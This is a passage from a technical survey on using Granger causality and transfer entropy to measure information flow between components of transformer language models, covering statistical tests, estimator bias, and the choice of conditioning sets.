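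Ladroue and colleagues, who favoured the trace, suggested that determinants might be numerically unstable in high dimensions. Barrett and colleagues simulated 30 random systems of eight variables with 3,000 observations each and found the determinant and trace versions about equally stable. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for a system that would make the determinant version unstable. After 130 generations, the worst standard deviation they found was 39% of the mean, and the trace version did about as badly on that system. However, eight variables are few compared with the hundreds of dimensions in a residual stream.

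The test for vectors is a likelihood-ratio test. Gutknecht and Barnett (2019) explain how it follows from Wilks' theorem in *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators*. If the source adds nothing to the prediction, the distribution of $n$ times the log ratio approaches a chi-squared distribution as $n$ grows. Its degrees of freedom are the number of coefficients that the restricted regression omits, which is the number of lags times the source dimension times the target dimension. In the scalar example, $400 \times 0.0305 = 12.2$ with one degree of freedom, and the p-value is again 0.0005.

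A chi-squared variable has a mean equal to its degrees of freedom. With one lag, a source with three coordinates and a target with five give 15 degrees of freedom, so a source that does not help predict the target still gives an average log ratio of $15/400 = 0.0375$. That is larger than the 0.0305 that was highly significant for two neurons. Researchers who rank pairs of components by the raw measure will therefore favour pairs with more dimensions unless they subtract this expected value. The chi-squared approximation fails when the number of predictors approaches the number of prompts.

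### What the test assumes

The regression measures only the linear part of a relationship. If a source is distributed symmetrically around zero and the target responds equally to its positive and negative values, the best-fitting coefficient is zero and the test has no power. The test can also give a false positive if the target depends nonlinearly on its own history and the source correlates with the nonlinear part.

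The F-test assumes independent errors of equal variance. Errors that are correlated across rows, as they usually are for tokens of the same prompt, make the effective sample smaller than $n$ and tend to make $F$ too large. Unequal variance can distort the test as much, even when the prompts are independent. Suppose the source is on for 40 of the 400 prompts, off for the rest, and has no effect on the target's mean. Those 40 prompts contain computer code, on which the target's errors have three times their usual standard deviation. The regression pools all the errors into one variance estimate, which is much too low for the 40 prompts that determine $\gamma$. Without a history term in the regression, a test at the 5% level then rejects in more than a third of cases. Standard errors that allow for unequal variance largely correct this. With 400 prompts, it matters less whether the errors are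 Gaussian, unless a few extreme activations dominate the sums.

*The right number of lags.* This applies when the rows are successive tokens or steps of a recurrent network. Consider a target that follows its own value from two steps ago, and a source that merely echoes the target after one step:

$$x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t \qquad\qquad y_t = x_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where both noise terms have variance 1. All the influence runs from $x$ to $y$. A test with one lag nevertheless gives a Granger causality of 0.64 from $y$ to $x$, because $y_{t-1}$ contains a noisy copy of $x_{t-2}$, which the restricted regression lacks. With two lags of the target in both regressions, the value is zero. Too many lags do not create such false links, but each one adds coefficients to estimate and makes the result noisier.

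Lagged tests also miss influence within a single step. Ding and colleagues describe a decomposition by Geweke that splits the total dependence between two series into the Granger causality in each direction and a third term, "instantaneous causality", which is computed from the correlation between the errors of the two full regressions. A lower layer's effect on a higher layer at the same token would be part of that third term.

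A single regression over a series has the same coefficients at every step, but the real relation may change. Attention heads have little context to attend to at the start of a text, for example. If two components' activations drift together as the context grows, or over the course of training, the drift can produce a false link between them.

The test needs a fine enough sampling interval. In *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, Barnett and Seth (2016) studied recordings sampled more slowly than the process they record. Slow sampling can create links where there are none and hide real ones. In their model, Granger causality decays exponentially as the interval grows beyond the delay of the influence. Neuroscientists often cannot avoid slow sampling, since brain scanners are slow compared with neurons. Interpretability researchers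 can record every token and every layer, so they face the problem only if they store a fraction of the activations to save space.

### Fitting one model or two

The standard procedure fits the two regressions separately. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis*, criticised this for series, on the ground that separate fits can give estimates with severe bias or high variance. The difficulty is that a source and a target may together need only a few lags, while the target on its own generally needs infinitely many. A simple system shows why:

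$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t \qquad\qquad y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

Both noise terms again have variance 1. In the first case, $a = 0$, the full regression needs only one lag, and its error variance is 1. The restricted regression omits $y$, but $y$ changes slowly, so every earlier value of $x$ provides a little more information about the current value of $y$. Predicting $x$ from its entire past gives an error variance of 1.53 and a Granger causality of $\ln 1.53 = 0.43$. With only one lag, the restricted error variance is 1.71 and the measure is 0.54, about a quarter too high. With two lags, the measure is 0.46. Adding more lags reduces the bias further, but the full regression must then include the same unneeded lags, which increases the variance of the estimate.

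Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that methods already in use had removed the problem. These methods fit only the full model. Its coefficients and noise variances determine how the target behaves on its own, so a researcher can calculate the restricted error variance without a second regression. In the system above, let $P$ be the remaining uncertainty (variance) about $y_{t-1}$ for someone who has seen only the past of $x$. It has to satisfy

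$$P = 1 + \frac{0.81\,P}{1 + 0.25\,P}$$

which gives $P = 2.12$, and the restricted error variance is $1 + 0.25P = 1.53$. The state-space method solves the general version of this equation, a Riccati equation, for any number of variables.

Barnett and colleagues reran one of Stokes and Purdon's examples, a three-variable system, with 10,000 simulated series of 500 observations. The single fit consistently had less bias and variance than the two separate fits, except in long series, where both errors became small. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, also repeated the simulations with an updated method and reported that the pitfalls were mitigated or solved. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, accepted this. They regretted not knowing about the earlier state-space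 papers and added that many analysts still fit two models, probably unaware of the problem.

The single fit requires a different null distribution because its estimate is not a likelihood ratio, so Wilks's theorem does not cover it. Gutknecht and Barnett showed that the estimate, multiplied by $n$, approaches a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, with weights that depend on the true coefficients of the system. In their simulations the weights never exceeded 1, though they could not prove that this always holds. If it does, a researcher who uses the ordinary chi-squared table will reject the null hypothesis too rarely.

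How much this bias matters for activations depends on what serves as time. The test on 400 prompts uses a single chosen history term in both regressions, so there is no infinite past to truncate and two separate fits are correct. For series of tokens or recurrent steps, the bias is real but mainly affects the size of the measure. If the source adds nothing and the full model has enough lags, a model of the target alone needs no more lags than the full model, so separate fits still give a valid test. Researchers can therefore use the F-test to check whether a link exists, but should use a single fit to compare the strengths of links.

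Stokes and Purdon's other objection, that Granger causality does not depend on the target's own dynamics, still stood after the exchange. In the system above, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 makes the target depend on its own past, yet Granger causality computed from the entire past remains 0.43. Barnett and colleagues do not see this as a problem, because the measure describes directed dependence between signals, not the mechanism that produces them. Stokes and Purdon answered that investigators usually want to know the mechanism and will tend to read "information flow" as a statement about it. They also objected that many papers report the causality values without the fitted model, which is needed to interpret them.

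## How is transfer entropy estimated when the relation is not linear?

Transfer entropy covers the nonlinear relations that a linear regression can miss, but its definition contains probabilities that researchers have to estimate from samples. Write $x$ for the target's activation, $h$ for its history and $y$ for the source's activation. The quantity to estimate is

$$T = I(x;y|h) = H(x,h) + H(y,h) - H(h) - H(x,y,h)$$

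and the data are $n$ recorded triples $(x_i, h_i, y_i)$.

### Binning

The simplest method cuts the range of each variable into bins, counts the observations in each combination of bins, and treats the shares as probabilities. Suppose a source neuron outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently each time, and the target copies it with probability 0.9, whatever the target's own past. Out of 1,000 observations, about 225 fall into each of the four combinations in which $x$ equals $y$, and about 25 into each of the other four. The history provides no information about $x$, so $H(x|h)$ is 1 bit. Knowing the source as well leaves

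$$H(x|h,y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$$

bits of uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits.

Counts fluctuate, and the fluctuations look like dependence. If $h$, $x$ and $y$ have $B_h$, $B_x$ and $B_y$ bins, the estimate is too high by approximately

$$\frac{B_h\,(B_x-1)(B_y-1)}{2n}$$

nats. The numerator is the number of free parameters that the source adds, as in the chi-squared test for vectors. In the binary example, the bias on 1,000 observations is only 0.001 nats. With ten bins per variable, it is $10 \times 9 \times 9/2000 = 0.405$ nats, or 0.58 bits. A source with no relation to the target would then appear to provide more information than the neuron that the target copied 90% of the time. Even this figure is too low, because the formula is accurate only when most combinations contain several observations, and here 1,000 combinations share 1,000 observations.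 For independent variables that fill their bins evenly, the expected estimate is about 0.69 bits.

Fewer bins reduce this bias but discard information. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8 share 0.74 bits, and cutting both at the median leaves 0.27. Coarse bins for the history can also create a false link. Suppose the source and the target each have a correlation of 0.8 with the history and are otherwise unrelated, so that the true transfer entropy is zero. Cutting all three at the median gives a transfer entropy of 0.014 bits, because knowing only whether the history is above its median does not remove everything that the source and the target have in common. With 1,000 observations, a test would usually declare this link significant. Moldovan and colleagues thresholded activations to 0 or 1, so they risked both losing information and finding false links.

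### Nearest neighbours

In 2004, Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published an estimator of mutual information, now known as KSG, that adapts its resolution to the data. It uses narrow intervals where observations are dense and wide ones where they are sparse. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each observation $i$, find the distance $\varepsilon_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two observations is the larger of their differences in $x$ and in $y$. A common choice is $k=3$.
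2. Count the other observations whose $x$ lies within $\varepsilon_i$ of $x_i$, whatever their $y$. Call this number $n_x$, and count $n_y$ in the same way.
3. Average over all observations: $I(x;y) = \psi(k) + \psi(n) - \langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1)\rangle$.

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects the error that the logarithm of a small count would introduce.

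Stefan Frenzel and Bernd Pompe extended the method to conditional mutual information in 2007. Their version searches for neighbours in all three variables together and then counts the observations that are within $\varepsilon_i$ in $h$ alone, in $x$ and $h$, and in $y$ and $h$:

$$T = \psi(k) + \langle \psi(n_h+1) - \psi(n_{xh}+1) - \psi(n_{yh}+1)\rangle$$

Suppose 40 observations have a history similar to that of observation $i$. Of these, 5 also have a similar target value and 6 a similar source value. If source and target were unrelated given the history, about $40 \times \tfrac{5}{40} \times \tfrac{6}{40} = 0.75$ observations would be similar in history, target and source. The actual number is $k=3$, so observation $i$ contributes a positive amount, 1.05 nats. Using the same distance for all the counts makes their errors partly cancel, which would not happen if a researcher estimated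 the four entropies separately.

The method assumes that the probability density hardly changes within the distance $\varepsilon_i$. When the dependence is strong or the observations are sparse, this assumption fails and the estimate is usually too low. Andrews, Kontras and colleagues (2026) note in *ATEMPO* that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the conditioning set. The method also requires continuous data. If a neuron outputs exactly zero on most inputs, many of its samples have neighbours at distance zero, which makes the counts meaningless. Adding a little noise to every value breaks these ties, and Andrews and colleagues did this for a target that took only four values.

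### Gaussian and Gaussian-copula estimates

For jointly Gaussian data, transfer entropy is half the Granger measure, so it can be computed from the covariance matrix alone. The Gaussian-copula estimate extends this to variables that are not individually Gaussian. It replaces each activation with its rank among the $n$ observations, divides the rank by $n+1$, and converts the result to the value with that cumulative probability under a standard Gaussian. It then applies the covariance formula to the converted values. The conversion is valid because a strictly increasing transformation of a single variable does not change its mutual information with other variables. The conversion also keeps a few extreme activations from dominating the result, though neurons with many exact zeros again cause ties.

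The estimate still assumes that the converted variables are jointly Gaussian, which means that the strength of the link cannot depend on the history. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2025), in *TENDE*, used a test system that violates this assumption. Its target is pure noise when its previous value was below a threshold, and has correlation $\rho$ with the source otherwise. With a threshold of zero and $\rho = 0.9$, the link is active half the time, and the true transfer entropy is

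$$-\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \ln(1-0.9^2) = 0.415 \text{ nats}$$

or 0.60 bits. Over all observations the correlation is only 0.45, so the Gaussian estimate is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.45^2) = 0.113$ nats, or 0.16 bits. Ranking makes no difference, because every variable in the system is already Gaussian. A neuron that responds to another only inside computer code could produce a similar error.

Vine copulas are more flexible and build the joint distribution from pairs of variables. To keep the number of parameters manageable, researchers commonly assume that the dependence within a pair does not change with the value of the conditioning variables, which rules out the same kind of system.

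### Bounds from prediction error

A classifier's error rate can also be converted into information. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, to predict a binary variable from a network's activations. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain a variable can be if someone guesses it with a known error rate. For a variable that is 0 or 1 equally often and a classifier with accuracy $a$ on new data, the inequality gives

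$$I \ge 1 - H_b(1-a)$$

where $H_b(p)$ is the entropy in bits of a variable that is 1 with probability $p$. A better classifier gives a higher bound. In the copying example, the best classifier has an accuracy of 0.9 and the bound is 0.531 bits, the exact value.

Venkatesh and colleagues were measuring information about a message, but the same calculation applies to transfer entropy if the predicted variable is a binary target. One classifier predicts $x$ from $h$ and $y$, another predicts it from $h$ alone, and the estimate is the difference between their bounds:

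$$T = I(x; y,h) - I(x;h)$$

This difference is not a lower bound on transfer entropy, because underestimating the second term raises it. Suppose that $x$ is 1 when $h$ is far from zero in either direction and 0 when it is close, that the two cases are equally common, and that 10% of the values of $x$ are flipped at random. The source is $y = |h|$, which adds no information once $h$ is known. A linear classifier cannot separate both extremes from the middle, so its best accuracy from $h$ alone is 0.70, which gives a bound of 0.12 bits. With $|h|$ as an additional input, its accuracy is 0.90 and the bound is 0.53 bits. The estimated transfer entropy is therefore 0.41 bits, although the true value is zero.

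More flexible classifiers would solve that problem, but the difference in accuracy can misestimate transfer entropy even when both classifiers are optimal. Suppose the history predicts the target perfectly on half of inputs and at chance on the other half, and the source indicates which half an input belongs to. Accuracy is 0.75 with or without the source, so the estimate is zero. The true transfer entropy is 0.31 bits, because the source reduces uncertainty about the target from 0.81 to 0.50 bits without changing any best guess.

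A classifier's cross-entropy does reflect such a change in confidence. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. The NJEE method estimates transfer entropy as the difference between two cross-entropies. Andrews and colleagues implemented it by dividing the target into eight equally common levels. They computed the cross-entropy on data held out from training, because a classifier is overconfident on its training data, which would make the transfer entropy estimate too high. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on a conditional entropy, so their difference is again neither an upper nor a lower bound on the transfer entropy.

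### Neural estimators of mutual information and directed information

Mohamed Ishmael Belghazi and colleagues introduced MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, in 2018. MINE trains a network $f$, the critic, to give high values to real pairs of $x$ and $y$ and low values to pairs that a researcher has made by shuffling one of the variables. It relies on an inequality known as the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

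$$I(x;y) \ge \mathrm{E}_{\text{real}}[f] - \ln \mathrm{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f}]$$

Equality holds for the best possible $f$, so training adjusts the critic to maximise the right-hand side. The lower bound is guaranteed only for true averages, so if a critic has memorised its training pairs, the estimate computed on those pairs can exceed the true value.

A researcher can estimate transfer entropy by running MINE twice, once with $y$ and $h$ and once with $h$ alone, and subtracting the second estimate from the first, but the errors of the two critics may not cancel. CCMI avoids the subtraction by training a classifier to distinguish real triples from altered ones, in which the source value comes from another observation with a similar history. Shuffling the source across all observations would make the estimate too high, because it would also destroy the source's relation to the history.

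Galeano Muñoz and colleagues cite David McAllester and Karl Stratos, who showed that estimators based on such lower bounds can need exponentially large datasets. This is a serious problem when there is a lot of information to measure. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee a lower bound much above $\ln n$ nats from $n$ observations, which is about 7 nats (10 bits) for 1,000 observations. Transfer entropy between two single neurons will rarely be that large, so overfitting is the more pressing problem. Murphy, Yin and Bassett (2024), in *Which bits went where?*, used a related bound, InfoNCE, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples per training batch (7 bits for their batches of 128). They tested it on a simulated network in which a third signal depends on whether two random binary signals differ. It recovered the 1 bit of transfer entropy from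 the two signals together, using 10,000 steps of data.

DINE, by Dor Tsur and colleagues, applies the Donsker–Varadhan bound to directed information. It uses recurrent networks, so it doesn't require a fixed history length. Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2024), in *TREET*, adapted the approach to transfer entropy with transformers. TREET compares the target with a reference variable $u$, which a program draws uniformly from the target's range:

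$$T = D\big(p(x|h,y)\,\|\,p(u)\big) - D\big(p(x|h)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, averaged over the values of $h$ and $y$. One transformer estimates the first term from the history and the source, and another estimates the second term from the history alone. A mask restricts their attention to a fixed number of past steps. TREET's definition of transfer entropy includes the source's present value, which makes it suitable for measuring influence between layers at the same token.

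Luxembourg and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the data grow, but the theorem does not specify how much data is needed. In simulated communication channels, the TREET and DINE estimates were both close to the known capacities, with larger errors in higher dimensions. However, training on a fixed set of recorded activations lacks the new data that a simulated channel can keep supplying.

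### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models, better known as image generators, learn to remove noise from data. TENDE adds noise to the target's value and trains a network to estimate the score, which is the direction in which the probability density of the noisy value rises fastest. The network estimates the score with the source and the history as inputs, and again with the history alone. If the source provides no further information about the target, the two scores are identical. Otherwise, transfer entropy is the average squared difference between them, weighted and added up over all noise levels:

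$$T = \int \frac{g_t^2}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\,\big\|S_{h,y} - S_h\big\|^2\,dt$$

where $t$ is the noise level, $g_t$ sets how fast noise is added, and $S$ is a score.

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues show that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and that errors common to both scores cancel. This version of the estimate is also never negative, which they count as an advantage. But this complicates testing, because when the true scores are identical, any remaining difference between the network's two errors makes the estimate positive. A small positive value is therefore not evidence of a link until a researcher has compared it with values from shuffled data.

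The researchers tested TENDE on the system with a threshold and on a linear Gaussian one, with 500 to 10,000 samples and five repetitions. The estimates approached the true values as the samples increased, and they stayed accurate when the researchers added irrelevant noise dimensions. TREET sometimes gave negative values in the same test. AGM, which assumes a parametric form for the distributions, did well when that form was correct.

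Results on real data are less reassuring. On the recording of heart rate and breathing that Schreiber had used, TENDE's estimate from breathing to heart rate was two to three times as large as its estimate in the other direction. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues say this agrees with earlier findings, including Schreiber's, but Schreiber's estimate was larger from heart rate to breathing. The choice of estimator and history lengths can evidently change which direction of influence appears stronger.

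TENDE needs a new network for every choice of history lengths. ATEMPO, a diffusion estimator that Andrews and colleagues published in October 2026, trains one network on randomly chosen history lengths and positions in the recording, so that a single fit covers all of them. They compared seven estimators on simulated systems with known transfer entropy:

| Estimator | Type | Mean relative error |
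|---|---|---|
| ATEMPO | diffusion | 8.3% |
| MINE | critic | 11.9% |
| TENDE | diffusion | 16.3% |
| CCMI | classifier on altered triples | 24.0% |
| NJEE | cross-entropy | 32.9% |
| PCMI | symbols that encode the values | 55.1% |
| NPEET | nearest neighbours | 56.0% |

The systems were roughly Gaussian with a single informative dimension, and the errors varied widely between them (the standard deviation of NPEET's error was 39 percentage points). MINE did better than TENDE here, the reverse of their ranking in TENDE's own paper. Each benchmark was produced by the developers of the method that did best in it, so neither is conclusive about how the methods rank.

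Entropies can also be computed with flow models, which learn an invertible or continuous transformation from one distribution to another. Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, use these models to estimate the entropy of a variable with and without knowledge of another. *FMMI* (2025) learns a transformation from independent pairs to real ones. Both methods estimate mutual information, so estimating transfer entropy would require conditioning on the target's history or subtracting one mutual information estimate from another.

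### Which estimator suits a scalar activation?

A pair of neurons with one history term is an easy case because it has only three dimensions. The first two sample sizes in the table below keep the bias from random fluctuations under 0.01 bits when there is no link. The others are rough guides based on a second test by Andrews and colleagues, who used each method to identify the delay between a source and a target.

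| Method | Observations | Cost per pair | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or Gaussian copula | about 70 | one small covariance matrix | too low if the relation is nonlinear or depends on the history |
| Binning | 2,600 with 4 bins, 58,000 with 10 | one round of counting | too high with few observations, often too low with coarse bins |
| Nearest neighbours | several hundred | a neighbour search, no training | too low for strong dependence |
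| Classifiers and critics | about 1,000 | one or two trained models | either |
| Diffusion | about 1,000 or more | minutes of training | either, but too high when there is no link |

In that second test, the nearest-neighbour method found the right delay in 68% of cases with 125 samples, compared with 32% for MINE and 11% for TENDE. With 1,000 samples, all three did about equally well, at 88% to 92%. The nearest-neighbour method can thus locate a link well even when it measures the link's size poorly, and locating links matters more when searching through many pairs.

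The diffusion estimators are too slow for such a search. One fit of TENDE or ATEMPO took about 5.8 minutes. At that rate, the 507,904 pairs of heads in the 32-layer model from the first section would take more than five years on one machine, even if each head's output were reduced to a single number. ATEMPO can reuse a fit for different history lengths, but it needs a new fit for each pair. A Gaussian-copula estimate is fast enough to run on every pair. Researchers could then apply the nearest-neighbour method to a random sample of the pairs that the copula estimate ruled out, to estimate how many nonlinear links it had missed.

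## Which other components must be conditioned on?

A pairwise test conditions on at most the target's own history. A trained network has thousands of other components, and conditioning on one more of them can remove a link, reveal one or create one. All three effects appear in systems of three or four variables, where the correct links can be read from the equations.

### Chains and forks

Suppose that a source $X$ affects a target $Y$ only through an intermediate component $Z$:

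$$Z = X + e_1 \qquad\qquad Y = Z + e_2$$

Here $X$ and the two noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1. The target $Y$ has variance 3, which falls to 2 when $X$ is known, so $I(X;Y) = \tfrac12\ln\tfrac32 = 0.203$ nats. When $Z$ is known, $X$ provides no further information about $Y$, so $I(X;Y|Z)$ is zero.

If the source also reaches the target directly, so that $Y = Z + 0.5X + e_2$, the value without conditioning rises to 0.377 nats, which covers both routes. Knowing $Z$ halves the variance of $X$, so the direct term adds only $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ to the target's remaining variance. The direct link alone therefore gives $I(X;Y|Z) = \tfrac12\ln 1.125 = 0.059$ nats. The indirect route alone gave 0.203 nats. These two values sum to less than 0.377 because both routes carry the same variable and reinforce each other.

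In a fork, two components $X$ and $Y$ both respond to a common cause $W$, and neither affects the other. If $X$ and $Y$ each equal $W$ plus independent noise, and $W$ and both noise terms have variance 1, then the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is 0.5 and $I(X;Y)$ is 0.144 nats, but $I(X;Y \mid W)$ is zero.

The terms chain and fork come from causal discovery, the field that infers causal structure from data. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) explains that both imply the same independences, so data alone cannot distinguish them. In a transformer, the order of layers often can, because at a single token a component below the source cannot be an intermediate step between source and target, and a component above the source cannot be its cause.

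### Total and direct influence

The conditioning set should include common causes of $X$ and $Y$, but whether it should include a component $Z$ that lies between them depends on the question. Holding $Z$ fixed blocks the influence that passes through it, so a researcher should leave $Z$ out to test whether $X$ influences $Y$ by any route (total influence) and include it to test whether any influence bypasses $Z$ (direct influence). Total influence is more useful for deciding which heads to ablate, and direct influence for drawing a diagram of the network's connections.

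Two heads are directly linked if the later head responds to the vector that the earlier one added to the residual stream, without any component in between mediating the effect. If the source is in layer 2 and the target in layer 9 of a model with 32 heads per layer, 192 heads and seven MLPs lie between them. (The MLP of layer 2 is included because an MLP reads the stream after the heads of its own block have added to it, as the equations in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* specify.) Conditioning on only 20 of these heads tests whether any influence bypasses those 20.

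A source can have direct influence on a target even when its total influence is zero. If the direct coefficient in the chain is $-1$, the $X$ terms cancel, leaving $Y = Z - X + e_2 = e_1 + e_2$. Then $I(X;Y)$ is zero, but $I(X;Y|Z)$ is 0.203 nats. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the general form of this cancellation. In a network, it would occur if one head wrote a vector to the residual stream and a later head subtracted it.

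### False links from conditioning

Conditioning on an additional component can create a dependence between a source and target that are otherwise independent. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent and both affect a later component, $D = X + Y + e$, where $X$, $Y$ and $e$ again each have variance 1. If $D$ is large and $X$ is small, then $Y$ is probably large. Given $D$, $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of $-0.5$, and $I(X;Y|D)$ is 0.144 nats, the same as in the fork without conditioning. Hasan and colleagues call a common effect such as $D$ a collider, and conditioning on anything that $D$ affects also creates a dependence.

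In a transformer, the residual stream above the target is a collider, because its sum includes the outputs of both source and target. Conditioning on later layers can therefore create false links, so a researcher should keep them out of the conditioning set. Analysing only the prompts that the model answered correctly can have the same effect, because the answer is also downstream of the target.

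Leaving out later layers does not solve the whole problem. Consider an intermediate component that responds to the source and to an unrecorded component $U$, which also drives the target:

$$Z = X + U + e_1 \qquad\qquad Y = U + e_2$$

The source has no influence on the target, and $I(X;Y)$ is zero. Conditioning on $Z$ gives 0.053 nats, nearly as much as the 0.059 for the real direct link above. Conditioning on both $Z$ and $U$ returns it to zero. A head reads a sum of many components' outputs, so an intermediate head will often respond to both the source and something else that the target reads. Testing for direct influence therefore requires recording these other causes as well as the intermediate heads.

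### Sources that act together

In the coin-flip example from the first section, the target is the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. One of those inputs is the target's own past. *Information Flows?*, by James, Barnett and Crutchfield, also considers a version with two separate sources, which could be two neurons $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Transfer entropy from either neuron is then zero, even though both influence the target. Transfer entropy conditioned on the other neuron detects both influences, but it assigns 1 bit to each source when the target's total entropy is only 1 bit.

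James and colleagues argued that people mistake conditioning for subtraction. $I(X;Y|Z)$ is not what $X$ and $Y$ share after someone has removed the influence of $Z$, since conditioning can also raise the value. They explained this with the partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

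$R$ is redundant information, available from either source. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique to the first and second sources, respectively, and $S$ is synergistic, available only from both together. An unconditioned test of the first source measures $R + U_1$. Conditioning on the second source removes $R$ and adds $S$, so the test then measures $U_1 + S$.

With duplicate sources, all the information is redundant. Suppose two heads output the same value on every input, with variance 1, and the target is $Y = X_1 + X_2 + e$. Each head provides $\tfrac12\ln 5 = 0.805$ nats about $Y$ alone but nothing given the other, although the two together account for 80% of the target's variance. The contribution of a near-duplicate is almost as hard to detect. If the second head equals the first plus noise of variance 0.01, the first provides 0.005 nats given the second, and a test at the 5% level needs about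 800 observations for an 80% chance of detecting it.

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) credits Lemeire and colleagues with the term "information equivalent" for the general case, in which either of two variables is as good as the other for predicting a third. They added tests for this condition to a standard causal discovery algorithm. A simpler safeguard is to test suspected duplicates jointly, as a single source with two coordinates.

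Exact exclusive-or is an extreme case. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, computed transfer entropy for all 16 functions of two binary inputs, with each input equally likely to be 0 or 1. Of the ten functions that use both inputs, only exclusive-or and its negation gave zero for each input. The other eight, such as AND and OR, gave 0.31 bits per input, or 0.62 bits in total, while the target's entropy is 0.81 bits. Tests that don't condition on the other input would therefore find most links of this kind but underestimate the two inputs' joint contribution.

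The critique applies more to the size of the measure than to its use for detecting links. A researcher who wants to know whether a neuron helps to predict the target can test it with and without conditioning on the other neuron and accept a positive result from either test, provided that both tests account for common causes. Measuring how much information came from that neuron alone would require isolating $U_1$, and James and colleagues noted that no method for this was broadly accepted. Two of them later proposed intrinsic transfer entropy with a third researcher, Zakirov. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) describes this measure as leaving out synergy, so a gap between it and ordinary transfer entropy indicates that sources act jointly.

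### The residual stream as a complete screen

Transformers have an obvious candidate for a conditioning set that covers every common cause. All influence on a component passes through the residual stream that it reads, so one could hold that stream fixed. The trouble is that the stream also fixes the target. A head's output at token $t$ is a function of the stream at tokens 1 to $t$, so for any earlier source $X$,

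$$I(X;\, a_{l,h,t} \mid r_{l-1,1}, \ldots, r_{l-1,t}) = 0$$

This holds whether the source is essential or irrelevant to the head's behaviour. For a neuron in an MLP, conditioning on the residual stream at the current token is enough.

Given the residual stream at every position after some layer, a model's next-token probabilities do not depend on how the stream was computed. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the residual Markov property in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They tested it at every layer by patching the stream from a run on one task into a run on another, and found zero divergence between the patched run's output distribution and that of the run that supplied the stream. The models they tested came from four families and had 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

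Conditioning on an intermediate layer fully screens off earlier layers only if it includes every position that the target reads. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that the information two layers share, given the layer between them, is small but not necessarily zero. It is exactly zero if the layers are represented by the residual stream at all positions, but it can be positive if they are represented by the stream at only one position, because attention brings in information from the others.

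Mechanistic Validity gives a formula for transfer entropy that conditions on every possible influence on the target except the source. But the source is a function of the embeddings and the components below it. If the conditioning set includes all of these at every position, they determine the source's activation, so adding the source cannot improve the prediction of the target.

So the researcher has to condition on less, for example on a few selected components or a compressed summary of the stream. Suppose a source $X$ and everything else in the stream, $V$, are independent, each with variance 1, and the target outputs $Y = X + V$. Without conditioning, $I(X;Y)$ is 0.347 nats. Conditioning on a summary that records $X + V$ with an error variance of 1 reduces this to 0.144 nats. An error variance of 0.1 reduces it to 0.023 nats, and a perfect record reduces it to zero. The network is the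 same in all four cases, so the apparent strength of the link depends on how accurate the summary is.

An incomplete summary also fails to control fully for common causes. In the fork above, conditioning on a recording of $W$ with an error variance of 1 reduces the false link from 0.144 to 0.059 nats, exactly the value of the real direct link in the chain. A more accurate recording would reduce the false link further, but in a transformer a sufficiently accurate one would eliminate the real links too. A positive result is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports its conditioning set, and it is more convincing if it holds under several reasonable sets.

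### Optimal causation entropy

Instead of fixing the conditioning set in advance, a researcher can build one for each target from the data. Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014), in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, proposed a procedure for this, known as oCSE. Causation entropy is conditional mutual information between a source now and a target one step later, given the current values of any set of components $K$:

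$$C_{X\to Y|K} = H(Y_{t+1} \mid K_t) - H(Y_{t+1} \mid K_t, X_t)$$

If $K$ contains only the target, this is transfer entropy with a history of one step. Sun and colleagues do not require $K$ to include the target's past, which they treat as one more candidate source. That suits an attention head because it has no past along depth.

The procedure has two stages for each target:

1. *Forward selection.* Start with an empty set. Add the candidate with the largest causation entropy given the components already in the set, and repeat until no remaining candidate adds anything.
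2. *Backward removal.* Take each selected component in turn and compute its causation entropy given the rest of the set. Remove it if the value is zero.

In practice, estimates are never exactly zero, so both stages need a significance test.

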